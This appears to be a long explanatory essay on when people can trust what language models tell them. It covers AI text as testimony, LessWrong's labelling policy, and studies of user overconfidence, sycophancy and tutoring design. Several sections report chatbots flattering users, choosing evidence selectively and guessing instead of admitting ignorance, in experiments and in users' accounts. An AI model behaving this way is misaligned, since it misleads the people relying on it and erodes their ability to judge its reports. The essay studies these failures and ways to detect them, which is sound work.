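Baier and Nguyen disagree less than they seem to. Nguyen accepts that trust between people often involves good will or commitment, and offers his account as an addition. He also notes that people may stop questioning someone precisely because they believe that person means well. Users should avoid doing this with a model. A hundred correct sums give a user evidence for no longer checking its arithmetic, but she has no such evidence about its advice if she stops checking it because the model seems to care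 about her.

### Why a model's text might not be testimony

A person who gives testimony vouches for a statement and accepts that others may question her about it and hold her to it. TsviBT (2025) argued in the LessWrong post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* that no one vouches or answers for a model's text in this way, and that people should not share it as though someone had written it.

TsviBT considers two people who think in different ways but publish identical texts. He argues that readers have reason to care where the words came from, even though they see only the words, because they mainly want contact with the mind that produced them. Suppose a surgeon writes that a certain operation is rarely worth the risk. Her readers learn something about the operation, but they can also ask which patients she had in mind, what would change her view, and whether she still holds it a year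 later.

Most of what people tell each other is hard to check, so listeners depend on the speaker. TsviBT argues that someone who makes an assertion implies that she is using words roughly as her listeners do, that the claim matters to the discussion, that she believes it, and that she formed the belief in a way that usually leads to the truth. Listeners then track her accuracy, often separately for different subjects. This only works if she accepts the consequences of being wrong. Someone who posts a model's false claim and later says she was just sharing AI output is asking for credit without accepting those consequences.

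Listeners also want to trace claims back to their source. In one of TsviBT's examples, David thinks a group should shut Alice out because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David has only one source. Unlabelled model text makes it easier to mistake one source for several. If Carol and Bob each asked the same model about a battle and posted its answer as their own, a reader would think the two accounts were independent.

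TsviBT then argues that a person rarely has a good reason to publish such text. If it contains something surprising that she hasn't investigated, she doesn't know it well enough to post it. If she has investigated it, she can write something better herself. If nothing in it is surprising, he sees little point in posting it.

The middle step is the weakest. The man with aphasia knew his own life better than anyone, but probably could not have written his autobiography without ChatGPT. A researcher working in a second language may understand her results perfectly and still need hours to write a page about them. TsviBT says he would rather read what a person struggled to write than a polished version, because he might work out what they meant. Many readers are less patient, and a reviewer who rejects a paper for its English won't try to work out what it means.

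### Four replies

For some claims, it hardly matters who makes them. A commenter under TsviBT's post imagined two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. If the number leads into a loop that never reaches 1, anyone with a computer can check this by following the steps, so the number would be just as valuable if a model had produced it. The other post collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans in nursing homes, and these would be worthless if a model had produced them.

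This reply holds for proofs, working code and anything else that readers can easily test. It applies to less of ordinary conversation than it may seem to. People ask each other what a job is like, whether a builder turned up on time, and how a treatment felt, and they have little besides the other person's word to judge the answers by.

A second reply is that most serious uses of models fall between the extremes. Uses range from asking for a synonym, to trading drafts with a model for an afternoon, to typing one line and posting whatever comes back. TsviBT partly accepts this, writing that the more a person changes the model's text, "the less my objection applies". But the amount of change is an imperfect guide. A LessWrong author used Claude to write a post that included a recollection of his unsupervised teenage years online. TsviBT at first gave that line as an example of something a model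 couldn't honestly contribute. The author then published his own earlier draft, which contained the recollection word for word.

Much human writing also fails TsviBT's test. People repeat news they haven't checked, cite papers after reading only the abstract, and write reviews for money. One LessWrong user objected that humans are terrible at testimony by default. TsviBT would probably agree with much of this, since he criticises people for sharing viral news. He learned not to do this after he excitedly shared a report that someone had decoded the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script, and found that people had been announcing this for months. Still, testimony isn't pointless just because people often do it badly. A person who spreads a false story can lose her friends' confidence, which gives her some reason to be careful next time.

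Finally, TsviBT described the models of 2025, and newer ones may differ. He claimed that there is no mind behind the text that investigates or corrects itself. Several commenters thought this was already false, because models could search for information, run code and fix their own mistakes. TsviBT answered that he meant the kind of investigation that creates interesting new concepts. Even this narrower claim is now out of date, because AI systems have proved long-standing mathematical conjectures.

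A commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* went further, saying that most large models now pass her tests for personhood, which earlier models failed. The tests include having preferences that a model can express fairly reliably, and the Sally–Anne test, which requires realising that Sally will look for her marble where she left it because she didn't see Anne move it. Passing these tests would make it more plausible that a model means what it says, but wouldn't give it a reputation to lose or make it accountable later for what it tells someone.

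### Whose testimony it is

TsviBT claims that a model's text is not testimony at all, and also that it is not the testimony of the person who publishes it. The first claim could stop being true as models change, but he thinks the second would hold even if models had minds. Suppose a woman posts her brother's account of a car accident as if she had seen it herself. His account may be good testimony, but it isn't hers, and she won't know the answer if a reader asks what colour the other car was.

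She could make some texts her own, however. Lawyers often draft a witness's statement from what the witness tells them. The witness reads it, corrects it, signs it, and may have to answer questions about it in court. The statement is then her testimony, although she chose few of the words. So a person can probably give testimony in a model's words too, if she knows from her own experience or inquiry that the claims are true, checks that the text says what she means, and is ready to answer for it. This takes more work than a quick read of a fluent draft.

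In March 2026, LessWrong's moderators based a rule on the narrower claim. Under their old guideline, anyone who used AI to help with writing was supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they hadn't verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The style requirement made this a ban in practice, which the moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

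*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced the new labelling requirement that worried the two writers who dictate their posts. Authors must label a model's text even if a person has since edited it. They don't have to label code, or facts and arguments that they found with a model's help and wrote up in their own words. Software rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector.

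These exceptions fit the idea of testimony quite well. Readers can run code to check that it works, and an author who states a model's argument in her own words is vouching for it. But one user objected that knowing which facts came from a model mattered far more than knowing which words did. The objection is fair, because an author can reword a statistic that a model made up and publish it without a label. Another user answered that careless writers could always find bad information on Google. The author is responsible for the mistake in both cases, but readers are still misinformed.

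The moderators agreed more on the rule than on the reasons for it. The announcement compares unlabelled model text to plagiarism, which is wrong partly because it misinforms readers about what the author believes. This objection requires only that someone else produced the text, so the moderators did not have to decide whether models have minds. Another moderator stressed reports of inner experience, such as "I was surprised by X". He argued that if a model invents these, editing usually can't turn them into testimony, and that labelling a post as half AI-written doesn't help readers who can't tell which half.

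A third moderator was more worried than the others that model text would damage the site's culture, and less worried about false statements beginning with "I". He thought authors implicitly vouch that each sentence is interesting and contributes to a wider conversation, whether or not it states their opinion. He wanted the blocks to look like quotations, but his colleagues had deliberately made them unobtrusive.

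These reasons would justify different rules. A model's summary of well-known background facts is harmless if the problem is false reports of feelings, since it contains none, but it may be as bad as anything else a model writes if the problem is that nobody has judged each sentence worth reading. One author suggested that he could declare that he stood by a post as much as if he had written it himself, which is roughly what the witness does when she signs. A moderator said he did not trust people to judge this correctly, but he was willing to check individual posts and let their authors skip the label.

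### Whether a machine can testify

The moderators took no position on whether a model can give testimony of its own. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Ori Freiman (2024) finds that most philosophical theories of testimony rule this out because of three assumptions about what a testifier must have.

The most common requirement for testimony is that the speaker intends to tell someone something. For this reason the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that passengers can reasonably believe them. But readers learn about Sylvia Plath from diaries published after her death, and philosophers who count these as testimony can't require that she meant to inform anyone.

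Theories of testimony also assume that others can judge a testifier as rational and responsible. When a computer gives a wrong answer, people blame the programmer or the user, not the computer. Finally, these theories assume that a hearer can trust the testifier. Baier's account of trust rules out trusting machines, but Nguyen's would allow it.

Freiman accepts that machines have no intentions, can't be responsible and can't be trusted as people can. He still thinks philosophers need a way to describe what happens when someone learns from one, and mentions that a conversation with ChatGPT changed his own views on affirmative action. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must generate and deliver it with no other person directly involved, and the hearer must experience it much as she would experience a person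 telling her the same thing. A defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction and a phone that reads out a person's text message don't qualify. Responsibility stays with the many people and companies behind the system, and Freiman leaves open how to divide it among them.

His definition of learning by AI-testimony adds only that the proposition is true, which seems too weak. If a model gives the correct date of a treaty by chance, the hearer meets all his conditions for knowing the date, but most philosophers would say she was just lucky. The requirement that the model resemble a human is also odd, because the resemblance helps explain why people are inclined to believe a chatbot but doesn't make the chatbot more likely to be right.

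Others think that the missing responsibility matters more than Freiman allows. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, start from the widely held view that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats assertion as an action that requires moral agency, and conclude that this lack of responsibility also affects when a machine's output can serve as a reason for belief. *AI assertion* sets two weaker conditions for assertion. A system's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and those who deal with the system must be able to sanction it. A model that has had only its initial training on text fails the first condition, because nothing has yet fitted its outputs to that function. Whether later versions can assert anything depends largely on what counts as a sanction. A user who gets bad advice can switch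 to a competitor, and the company can retrain the model, but neither is much like a person losing her reputation.

Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes sensitivity to norms from responsibility under them. A model can skilfully follow the rules of conversation, apologising and correcting itself when it should, yet bear no responsibility for what it says. Leighton warns that people who confuse the two may let developers and institutions avoid answering for harm. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* suggests treating an AI as a testifier only within a scientific model. Physicists can learn about a gas by treating its molecules as tiny billiard balls, without believing that they are. Similarly, someone could ask when to defer to an AI as she would to a witness, without believing that it vouches for anything.

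The most practical question is when a user may believe what a model tells her. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) illustrates the main positions with an example. Almost everyone agrees that it is reasonable to believe a truthful friend who says that a road is closed. If a new neighbour says so, reductionists hold that you need some positive evidence that he is reliable, while anti-reductionists hold that you need only have no reason to doubt him.

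DuVall concludes that a model can qualify as a credible expert under the right conditions, but that a belief based only on its word is not justified on either of the two views considered, or on one that combines them. DuVall acknowledges that these conclusions seem to conflict. They fit together better if a model can be good at a subject without deserving a stranger's belief. People trust a neighbour somewhat because they know roughly how neighbours tend to be wrong, but a user who wants to believe a model needs evidence about that particular model.

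### What a user can check

She can get a good deal of such evidence, though not always the kind that she would use to judge a person.

| | A person | A model |
|---|---|---|
| **Track record** | Friends and colleagues often know what she is usually right about | Companies and independent firms publish test results, but a new version may do better or worse |
| **Incentives** | Often guessable, as with a salesman on commission, but she may hide them | The company's interest in keeping customers is obvious, but its effect on any one answer is not |
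| **Memory of past claims** | She usually remembers her main claims and can explain why she changed her mind | It may not have access to earlier conversations, but the user can keep an exact transcript |
| **Admitting ignorance** | Varies with the person and with what she has to lose | May vary between models, and testers can measure it |
| **Repeatable tests** | She remembers the question and soon gets annoyed | The user can ask again in a fresh conversation as often as she likes |

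TsviBT's claim that model text is not open to inquiry is true for someone who reads it in another person's post. But a user talking with the model can ask for definitions, examples, sources and the best opposing argument. She may get better answers than most people would give her, though she can't make the model regret a bad one.

TsviBT also claimed that models rarely answer "I don't know". A person asked about seventeenth-century Spain will generally say that they don't know, unless they especially want to look clever, whereas the models he questioned about reproductive biology often gave him false or misleading summaries. That was his own experience in 2025, and it may not hold for every model or subject. Testers can ask a model questions with known answers and count how often it guesses instead of answering that it doesn't know.

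How often a model guesses matters a lot to someone who can't check its answers. Suppose two models can each answer 50 questions out of 100 correctly. One guesses wrongly on 30 of the other 50 and leaves the rest unanswered, so any answer it gives has a 63 per cent chance of being right. The other guesses wrongly on only five, so the chance is 91 per cent. Models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, so a low rate of guessing doesn't by itself make a model the better source. People guess too, for example when they are selling something or sitting an exam.

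The clearest advantage a model has over a person is that users can test it repeatedly. Some users think of it as a collaborator they don't trust but can experiment on freely. A teacher considering using a model to mark essays could first give it 30 old ones whose marks she already knows. She could then run the same essays again the next day and see which marks changed. A human examiner would remember the essays and might reasonably refuse to mark them again.

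A biased source can still be useful. Suppose a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time. You can get a fair result from it, even if you don't know the bias, by tossing it twice, ignoring the result if both tosses match, and otherwise going by which side came first. Heads then tails has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 per cent, and so does tails then heads. This method discards 68 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for a fair coin.

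The trick works only because the bias stays the same from one coin toss to the next. A model's bias may change with the wording of the question or the length of the conversation, so users can't expect to cancel it out this way. Users can also test a model only on questions they can already answer or check, and they most want help with other questions.

Nguyen describes how climbers come to trust a rope. They jump off and let it catch them until they are bored, then climb a little higher and do it again, until they can concentrate on the climb without thinking about the rope. A user can test a model in a similar way, and for a narrow task that she repeats every day, she may reasonably stop checking every answer. But a rope is used for only one thing, and nobody replaces it overnight. A model that marks history essays well may still be bad at chemistry, and after an update the teacher would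 need to test it on her 30 old essays again.

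## How users correct for the model's biases

If a teacher tests a model on 30 old essays and finds that it favours long ones, she can allow for that when it marks the next batch. Most users never run such a test, so they have to notice while they work that an answer needs correcting. They often don't, because people tend to overrate the work they do with a model.

### Misjudging one's own results

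*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the two studies of logical reasoning in which people overestimated their results. In the first, 246 people had to consult ChatGPT on each of 20 problems from the American law school admission test. On average they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. About 59 per cent described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the questions and accepting the answers.

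In the second study, the researchers split 452 people into a group with ChatGPT and a group without, and promised them a bonus for accurately guessing their own scores. The ChatGPT group got 13.3 problems right on average and guessed 17.1, while the other group got 9.7 right and guessed 13.6. Both groups overrated themselves by nearly four problems, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have caused the overconfidence. But it didn't correct the overconfidence either, and people who think they have made three mistakes when they have made seven will stop checking too soon.

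They also had little idea which answers to check. In the second study, people with ChatGPT gave their right answers an average confidence of 86 out of 100 and their wrong answers 83. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, you could use that person's confidence to pick the right one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The figure for people without ChatGPT was similar, at 61 per cent.

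In both studies, people who rated their technical knowledge of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, although this may only mean that confident people rate both their knowledge and their scores highly. The sessions averaged less than an hour, so the studies can't show the effects of years of use. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small-to-moderate declines in how accurately people judge their own thinking when they routinely hand work to AI.

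Users are less likely to correct for a model's bias when the model agrees with them, because they have no reason to look again. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people changed about a third of their answers when the program disagreed, but only 0.3 per cent when it agreed.

A good correction therefore shouldn't depend on the user sensing that something is wrong. Very different kinds of evidence support the usual corrections.

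| Correction | How it is meant to work | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | The user discounts what the model says | Experiment on users; simulation |
| Hiding one's own view | The model has nothing to agree with | Experiments on models; users' reports |
| Asking for objections | The user sees evidence against her view | A related experiment on users; users' reports |
| Asking from the opposite side | A model that agrees with both sides gives itself away | Measurements of models; one user's report |
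| Comparing runs or models | Chance errors show up as disagreements | Experiments on models; users' reports |
| Checking sources | The user gets evidence from outside the model | Simulation |

### Warnings

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings in their second experiment on biased autocomplete. According to PsyPost, they recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. They then warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the task and told others right after it. Neither warning reduced the shift in people's opinions. This surprised Williams-Ceci, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation.

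A warning may fail because it doesn't change what the person writes. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may infer their opinions from their own essays, or that writing about the assistant's points may make those points come to mind more easily. Both could happen to someone who knows the assistant is biased. She wonders whether people need the warning at the moment a suggestion appears.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated how a warning could affect a perfect reasoner. Their simulated user starts out 50 per cent sure of a claim and tells a chatbot what she thinks in each of 100 rounds. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one of them. When it is sycophantic, it picks or invents whatever best supports what she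 just said. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how often she became at least 99 per cent sure of something false.

A user who suspected nothing was misled in half of her conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. She was misled much less often if she knew how sycophancy worked and only had to estimate how often it occurred. But a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10 to 50 per cent of its answers still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Above that level, the pattern became obvious and she learned to ignore it. A warning may therefore help least against a model that is sycophantic only some of the time.

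Real users have more trouble correcting for flattery than this hypothetical one. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, but others accepted it or even liked it. They also describe two men who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy during long delusional episodes but kept believing them.

Warnings can also make people doubt true statements. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), attributing statements to AI slowed people's responses and shifted their judgements of well-established, unbiased statements about gender, though only in one group.

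### Hiding one's own view

A user can make it harder for a model to flatter her by not telling it what she thinks. Suppose a tenant who is 50 per cent sure that her lease lets her keep a dog tells a sycophantic model that she thinks it does. Suppose also that the model agrees with her 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 60 per cent of the time when she is wrong. If it agrees, the chance that she is right rises only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent.

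Now suppose she asks what the lease says about pets without giving her opinion. Suppose also that the model's answer matches her view 80 per cent of the time when she is right and 30 per cent of the time when she is wrong. The answer is then as informative as the frank friend's in the earlier example about quarrels, and a match raises the chance that she is right to about 73 per cent.

The model's disagreement is about equally strong evidence against the user's view whether she stated it or hid it. It lowers the chance that she is right to 20 per cent if she stated her view and 22 per cent if she hid it. But when she is wrong, the model corrects her only 40 per cent of the time if she stated her view, compared with 70 per cent if she hid it. A sycophantic model's objections are worth taking seriously, but it raises too few of them. Hiding her view has a small drawback, because the model will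 also contradict her more often when she is right.

Experiments on models support the direction of this change, though not these particular numbers. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found that models were substantially more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions. Sycophancy also increased when statements sounded more certain or were in the first person. Turning the user's statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

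A user who sounds unsure of her opinion can still sway the model, so leaving the opinion out is safer. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models and found that they agreed more when the user sounded tentative than when she sought agreement with "right?". Many didn't agree when she added "right?" but did when she stated the same preference plainly. This seems to conflict with Dubois and colleagues' finding about certainty, perhaps because ending a question with "right?" is different from stating a firm belief. In both cases, though, the model's answer depended on how the user presented her view.

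The rest of the conversation can also reveal the tenant's opinion. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests that earlier messages and stored memories can affect how sycophantic a model is. If she has spent an hour complaining about her landlord, the model may favor her side even when she words a question about the lease neutrally. She would do better to start a new conversation with the memory feature turned off.

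Users who hide their opinion from a model to avoid biasing its answer can also withhold evidence. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a model that changes its answer after the user gives an opinion may be updating rationally. If a nurse thinks a rash is measles, her opinion is a good reason to take measles more seriously. She can give the model most of that information by describing the rash in detail and leaving out the diagnosis.

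In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users described trying to counter sycophancy by asking neutral questions, writing in a colder, more technical tone, and saving standing instructions. Their accounts don't show how well these methods work.

### Asking for objections

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) is the closest test of this on users. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, people stated their guess, said how sure they were and got another example from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. Four of the chatbot's five versions are compared below.

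| What the chatbot supplied | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever it gave by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random examples of the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as the one that had instructions to confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths explain why this would mislead even a careful reasoner. After seeing an example *d*, she should update her belief in a hypothesis *h* like this:

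P(*h* | *d*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

This works if the examples come from the true rule, regardless of her guess. But if the chatbot assumes her guess of "up by two" is right and offers 8-10-12 to fit it, she will wrongly count that example as support. More such examples will make her more confident without bringing her closer to the truth.

Counterexamples seem to have helped, but the difference between 5.9 and 14.1 per cent only just passed a one-sided statistical test. The researchers had told the chatbot to supply objections without the participants asking for them. The task was also to guess a number rule, which is very different from defending an opinion one cares about.

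Random examples helped much more, possibly because a counterexample such as 2-8-14 rules out "up by two" but still fits "evenly spaced", whereas a random set of even numbers can rule out several wrong guesses at once. A user could similarly ask for evidence chosen without regard to her view. The councillor who thinks free entry doubles museum visits could ask for figures from every museum in the region that changed its prices, instead of cases that support or contradict her.

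Asking a model to attack an idea also replaces one bias with another. Suppose it finds a serious-sounding objection to 98 per cent of wrong ideas and 95 per cent of right ones (these rates are invented too). Hearing an objection would then lower a user's confidence that an idea is right from 50 per cent to only 49. She learns almost nothing from the fact that the model objected, so she has to judge whether the objection is any good.

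The effect of asking for criticism may also wear off. The programmer Tyson Chan, in *I Can't Tell If My Ideas Are Good Anymore*, says that when he politely asked for critical feedback, the model was agreeing with him again after three or four exchanges. Telling it to be brutal worked for one or two exchanges more, and giving it a sceptical character to play worked for eight to twelve in total. He doesn't say how many conversations he counted or how he judged that the model was agreeing again, so these numbers are only one person's rough account.

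### Asking from the other side and asking again

A user can test for sycophancy by asking the same question in two separate conversations and taking opposite sides. Batista and Griffiths note that a chatbot is likely to agree both with someone who thinks films are getting longer and with someone who thinks they are getting shorter. Chan came across this tendency by accident. He proposed splitting part of a program into separate services, and Claude praised the idea. When he then suggested a simple database instead, Claude said that was much better.

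The tenant could use this test on the model that agrees with her 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 60 per cent when she is wrong. In one conversation she says she thinks the lease allows dogs, and in another that she thinks it forbids them. If the lease does allow them, the model will say so both times in 36 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.4) and will be wrong both times in 6 per cent (0.1 × 0.6). So when its two answers match, they are right 86 per cent of the time. The answers conflict in the remaining 58 per cent of cases, and she learns nothing from them.

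Like the trick with the biased coin, comparing answers to opposing prompts works only if the bias is the same both times and the two answers are independent. If the model has learned something false about leases, it could give the same wrong answer every time. Researchers use opposing prompts to measure sycophancy in models, but those measurements don't show how well users judge when they compare the answers themselves.

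Repeating a neutral question can catch random errors. If the tenant hides her view and the model's answer matches it once, the chance that she is right is 73 per cent. If two runs both match it and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.09), or 88 per cent. But if the second run repeats the mistakes of the first, the chance stays at 73 per cent. For two runs of one model, it is probably between these figures.

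A different model should repeat fewer of the first model's mistakes, but it may also tend to flatter the user. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* tested 106 models, and all of them changed their answers depending on how the user sounded. Someone who asks five models the same leading question could get five flattering answers and mistake them for independent support.

The models also have to answer separately. Chan describes letting three AI agents build on each other's proposals for a to-do list. One suggested separate services, the next added software to manage them, and the third added a system for recording every event. The plan became hugely complicated, and all three agents approved it.

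### Checking sources

The corrections so far all rely on getting better answers from a model, whereas checking its sources gives the user evidence from outside the model. The tenant can read the clause in her lease, and a lawyer can look up a case to see whether it exists and matches the model's description.

Correcting for a chatbot's sycophancy works better against false statements than against one-sided ones. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true evidence. It led the unsuspecting user into false certainty less often than a chatbot that could make evidence up, but more often than an impartial one, because it could choose which truths to mention. For the user who knew about sycophancy, the truthful version led to false certainty more often than the one that invented evidence. The researchers suspect that selective evidence leaves fewer signs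 of flattery than invented evidence does.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several forms of sycophancy that checking the stated facts would miss. A model may leave out an awkward caveat, hint at agreement through "balanced" wording, or match its confidence to the user's.

A better check therefore includes at least one source that the model didn't choose. If a model tells the councillor about three museums where free entry worked, she can confirm all three and still be wrong about museums in general. She might then look for a museums association's review herself, which might show how many other museums tried free entry and saw no change.

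### When to ask for criticism

James Miller, the economics professor who came to rely on AI after a stroke, combines several of these methods. He starts with a central claim and has the model expand it into related arguments, examples and counterarguments, then keeps only the strongest. He tries different orders for the sections. Once he has some text, he asks the model to rewrite particular sentences and transitions, not the whole piece. He also has it argue against his claims, and he revises them until they withstand its objections. Throughout, he rejects anything that breaks his rules for style and structure.

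Miller got this account of his method by asking ChatGPT to describe how he used it, and he posted the answer. It describes him as a disciplined writer who never accepts output that falls short, which may be true but is also what a sycophantic model would write. Nobody has compared articles written in this order with articles written in another.

Another LessWrong user admired the article Miller had written with AI's help and doubted that he could have produced it alone. But the user objected to starting by giving a model a thesis and asking for ways to support it. Doing so invites sycophancy and produces arguments that sound good but may be wrong. The user thought the criticism should come before anyone spends time writing an article around a mistake.

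Miller's best reply would be that he asks for counterarguments in the first step too, and that a new idea may need some development before anyone can criticise it fairly. A one-sentence thesis leaves so much out that a model can easily find fault with it.

The objection still seems right that Miller asks for criticism too late. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, examples that fitted people's guesses made them more confident without helping them find the rule. By the time Miller asks the model to attack his thesis, he has already read the best case for it and done much of the writing, which makes the thesis harder to give up. Asking for the strongest objections and a rival explanation at the start would take a few minutes. If the idea survived, he could still develop it and attack it again in its final form. Early objections, like notes written before consulting a model, give the user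 something to compare the model's case with.

### When correction goes too far

People who learn that a model has been flattering them may also stop trusting their own judgement. Chan had been programming with Claude for months. He would propose a design, Claude would call it brilliant, and three weeks later he would realise that it was far too complicated. Eventually he couldn't tell whether any of his ideas were good. In July 2025 he posted a warning on LessWrong, which he had written with help from an AI, telling people in his position to stop discussing their ideas with AI and talk to real people.

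One reader replied that most people are bad at giving feedback too. The reader said that people are less positive than AI but not much better at telling good ideas from bad ones, and that it is harder to get them to explain their reasons. Chan answered that this had opened his mind and that perhaps he had been holding AI to an unreasonably high standard. He then noticed that he had abandoned his main point after one reasonable objection, and had asked an AI how to word his reply so that he wouldn't look stupid.

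The objection didn't defeat Chan's point, because a model's praise can be worthless even if people are poor judges of ideas. He seems to have given way because someone disagreed with him, which is no better than feeling confident because a model agreed. Still, changing one's mind after a good objection is usually a strength, and this was a single exchange that Chan treated partly as a joke.

Discovering the flattery had given him a reason to doubt his ideas in general, but no way to tell which ones were bad. The people who saw random examples in Batista and Griffiths's experiment were in a similar position. Their confidence fell by 57 points on average, but about 70 per cent of them still hadn't found the rule, though they were better off than people who were sure of a wrong answer.

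LessWrong users disagreed about what someone in Chan's situation should do. Some recommended standing instructions that tell the model to be sceptical, and Chan later developed elaborate ones. Another user thought he should first get some distance from models. This user mentioned that LessWrong's moderators hear from about 20 people a day who believe an AI has helped them find important patterns, mostly in ideas that make little sense. Someone already carried away by a model may not be able to judge whether new instructions have corrected its biases.

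The reader who had objected to Chan's post also said that talking to people or AI is never enough, and that eventually you have to try things. Chan had found out that his designs were bad when he built them. If he had built a small version in an afternoon, he could have found out much sooner. He would also have learned which of his ideas worked, which would have given him some reason to trust his own judgement again.

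## How assistants are built to give or withhold help

A user who wants to protect her own thinking has to remember her precautions every time, and she is most likely to skip them when she is tired or in a hurry. Most assistants answer unless someone tells them not to, but a developer can build in some of these precautions, for example by having the assistant ask what she has already tried.

### Why the answer comes first

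A pupil who types "(5/6 − 1/3) ÷ 2/5" into a chatbot will usually get 5/4, perhaps with the working. Developers train models to follow instructions and adjust the models partly based on people's ratings, and someone who asked for an answer will probably rate an answer more highly than a guiding question. A company whose chatbot withheld answers would also risk losing users to competitors.

Companies get users' ratings within seconds, but they never see the tests that show, weeks later, what those users learned. Fan points out that companies' records of conversations cover tasks and outputs but not what users can later do alone. A company would have to start measuring that ability before it could train a model to improve it.

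Answering at once also suits many people. Fan reports that coursework accounts for about one in eight conversations on one major assistant, and that the most common pattern (32.6 per cent) is to hand over a task and take the result.

A developer who wants an assistant to limit its help can tell it, for example, to give only hints, using instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Further training can make this behaviour more reliable. The interface can also hide a suggestion until the user has written something. Finally, the developer can charge for help, delay it or make it take more effort to request.

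Instructing a language model to tutor may not be enough to make it a good tutor. Fan cites a comparison in which language models only marginally reproduced how an established tutoring program adapts to each learner. The model that followed instructions best tended to give feedback that was too direct.

### Putting a price on help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tested whether the price of help matters. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles, using five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes when some could ask for help, then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents at first. One group paid 0.1 points for each request, another paid 0.18, and a third had no help. The help came from a simulated AI that revealed one object's correct place at a time and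 never made a mistake.

People were randomly assigned a price for help, so differences between the groups are evidence of the price's effect. People asked for help 6.7 times on average when it was cheap and 3.3 times when it was expensive. When everyone worked alone again, the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the expensive-help group and 92 for the group without help.

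The difference in speed is fairly convincing (*p* = 0.01 against the group without help), although the researchers compared several outcomes. The difference in requests is less convincing because it was significant only on a lenient one-sided test (*p* < 0.10). All three groups placed more objects correctly per minute at the end than at the start, so any harm was in learning less than they could have, rather than losing skill.

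Wu and colleagues also found that people who had asked for help did worse afterwards, placing 3.42 objects correctly per minute against 3.86 for everyone else (42 people who had no help available and 33 who chose not to ask). This is only a correlation. People who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask, and might have done worse anyway.

A statistical model of the results allows for where people started. It estimates each person's gain in ability, δ, roughly as follows:

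δ = 0.67 − 0.53θ + 0.125*S*

θ is the person's initial ability and *S* is the share of the middle phase that she spent working before asking for help, both relative to the average participant. Weaker participants gained more, and so did those who worked alone for longer. One extra minute alone, out of 20, went with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers. The number of requests made no difference once the model allowed for initial ability.

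This fits the idea that trying first matters more than avoiding help. But participants chose when to ask for help, and the estimate for *S* is barely distinguishable from zero (95 per cent interval 0.002 to 0.246). Wu and colleagues suggest that assistants could delay their help or encourage a first attempt, but they didn't test either approach.

### Questions that students ignored and feedback that taught

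Withholding an answer does little good if the learner then does nothing. *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?* (Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues, 2025) followed 329 students through a 12-week university course in design and programming. The students wrote study materials for each other, such as multiple-choice questions, and an AI commented on their drafts. Some students, chosen at random, received directive feedback, which told them what to change and sometimes suggested exact wording. Others received only prompts to reflect, for example on whether the question would make sense to someone who hadn't seen the options. A third group received a mix of the two.

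Students revised 12.1 per cent of their drafts after reflective prompts, 21.1 per cent after directive feedback and 27.5 per cent after feedback that combined the two. The last two figures did not differ significantly, and the combined feedback was also about 50 words longer than the directive feedback, so the combination itself may not have helped.

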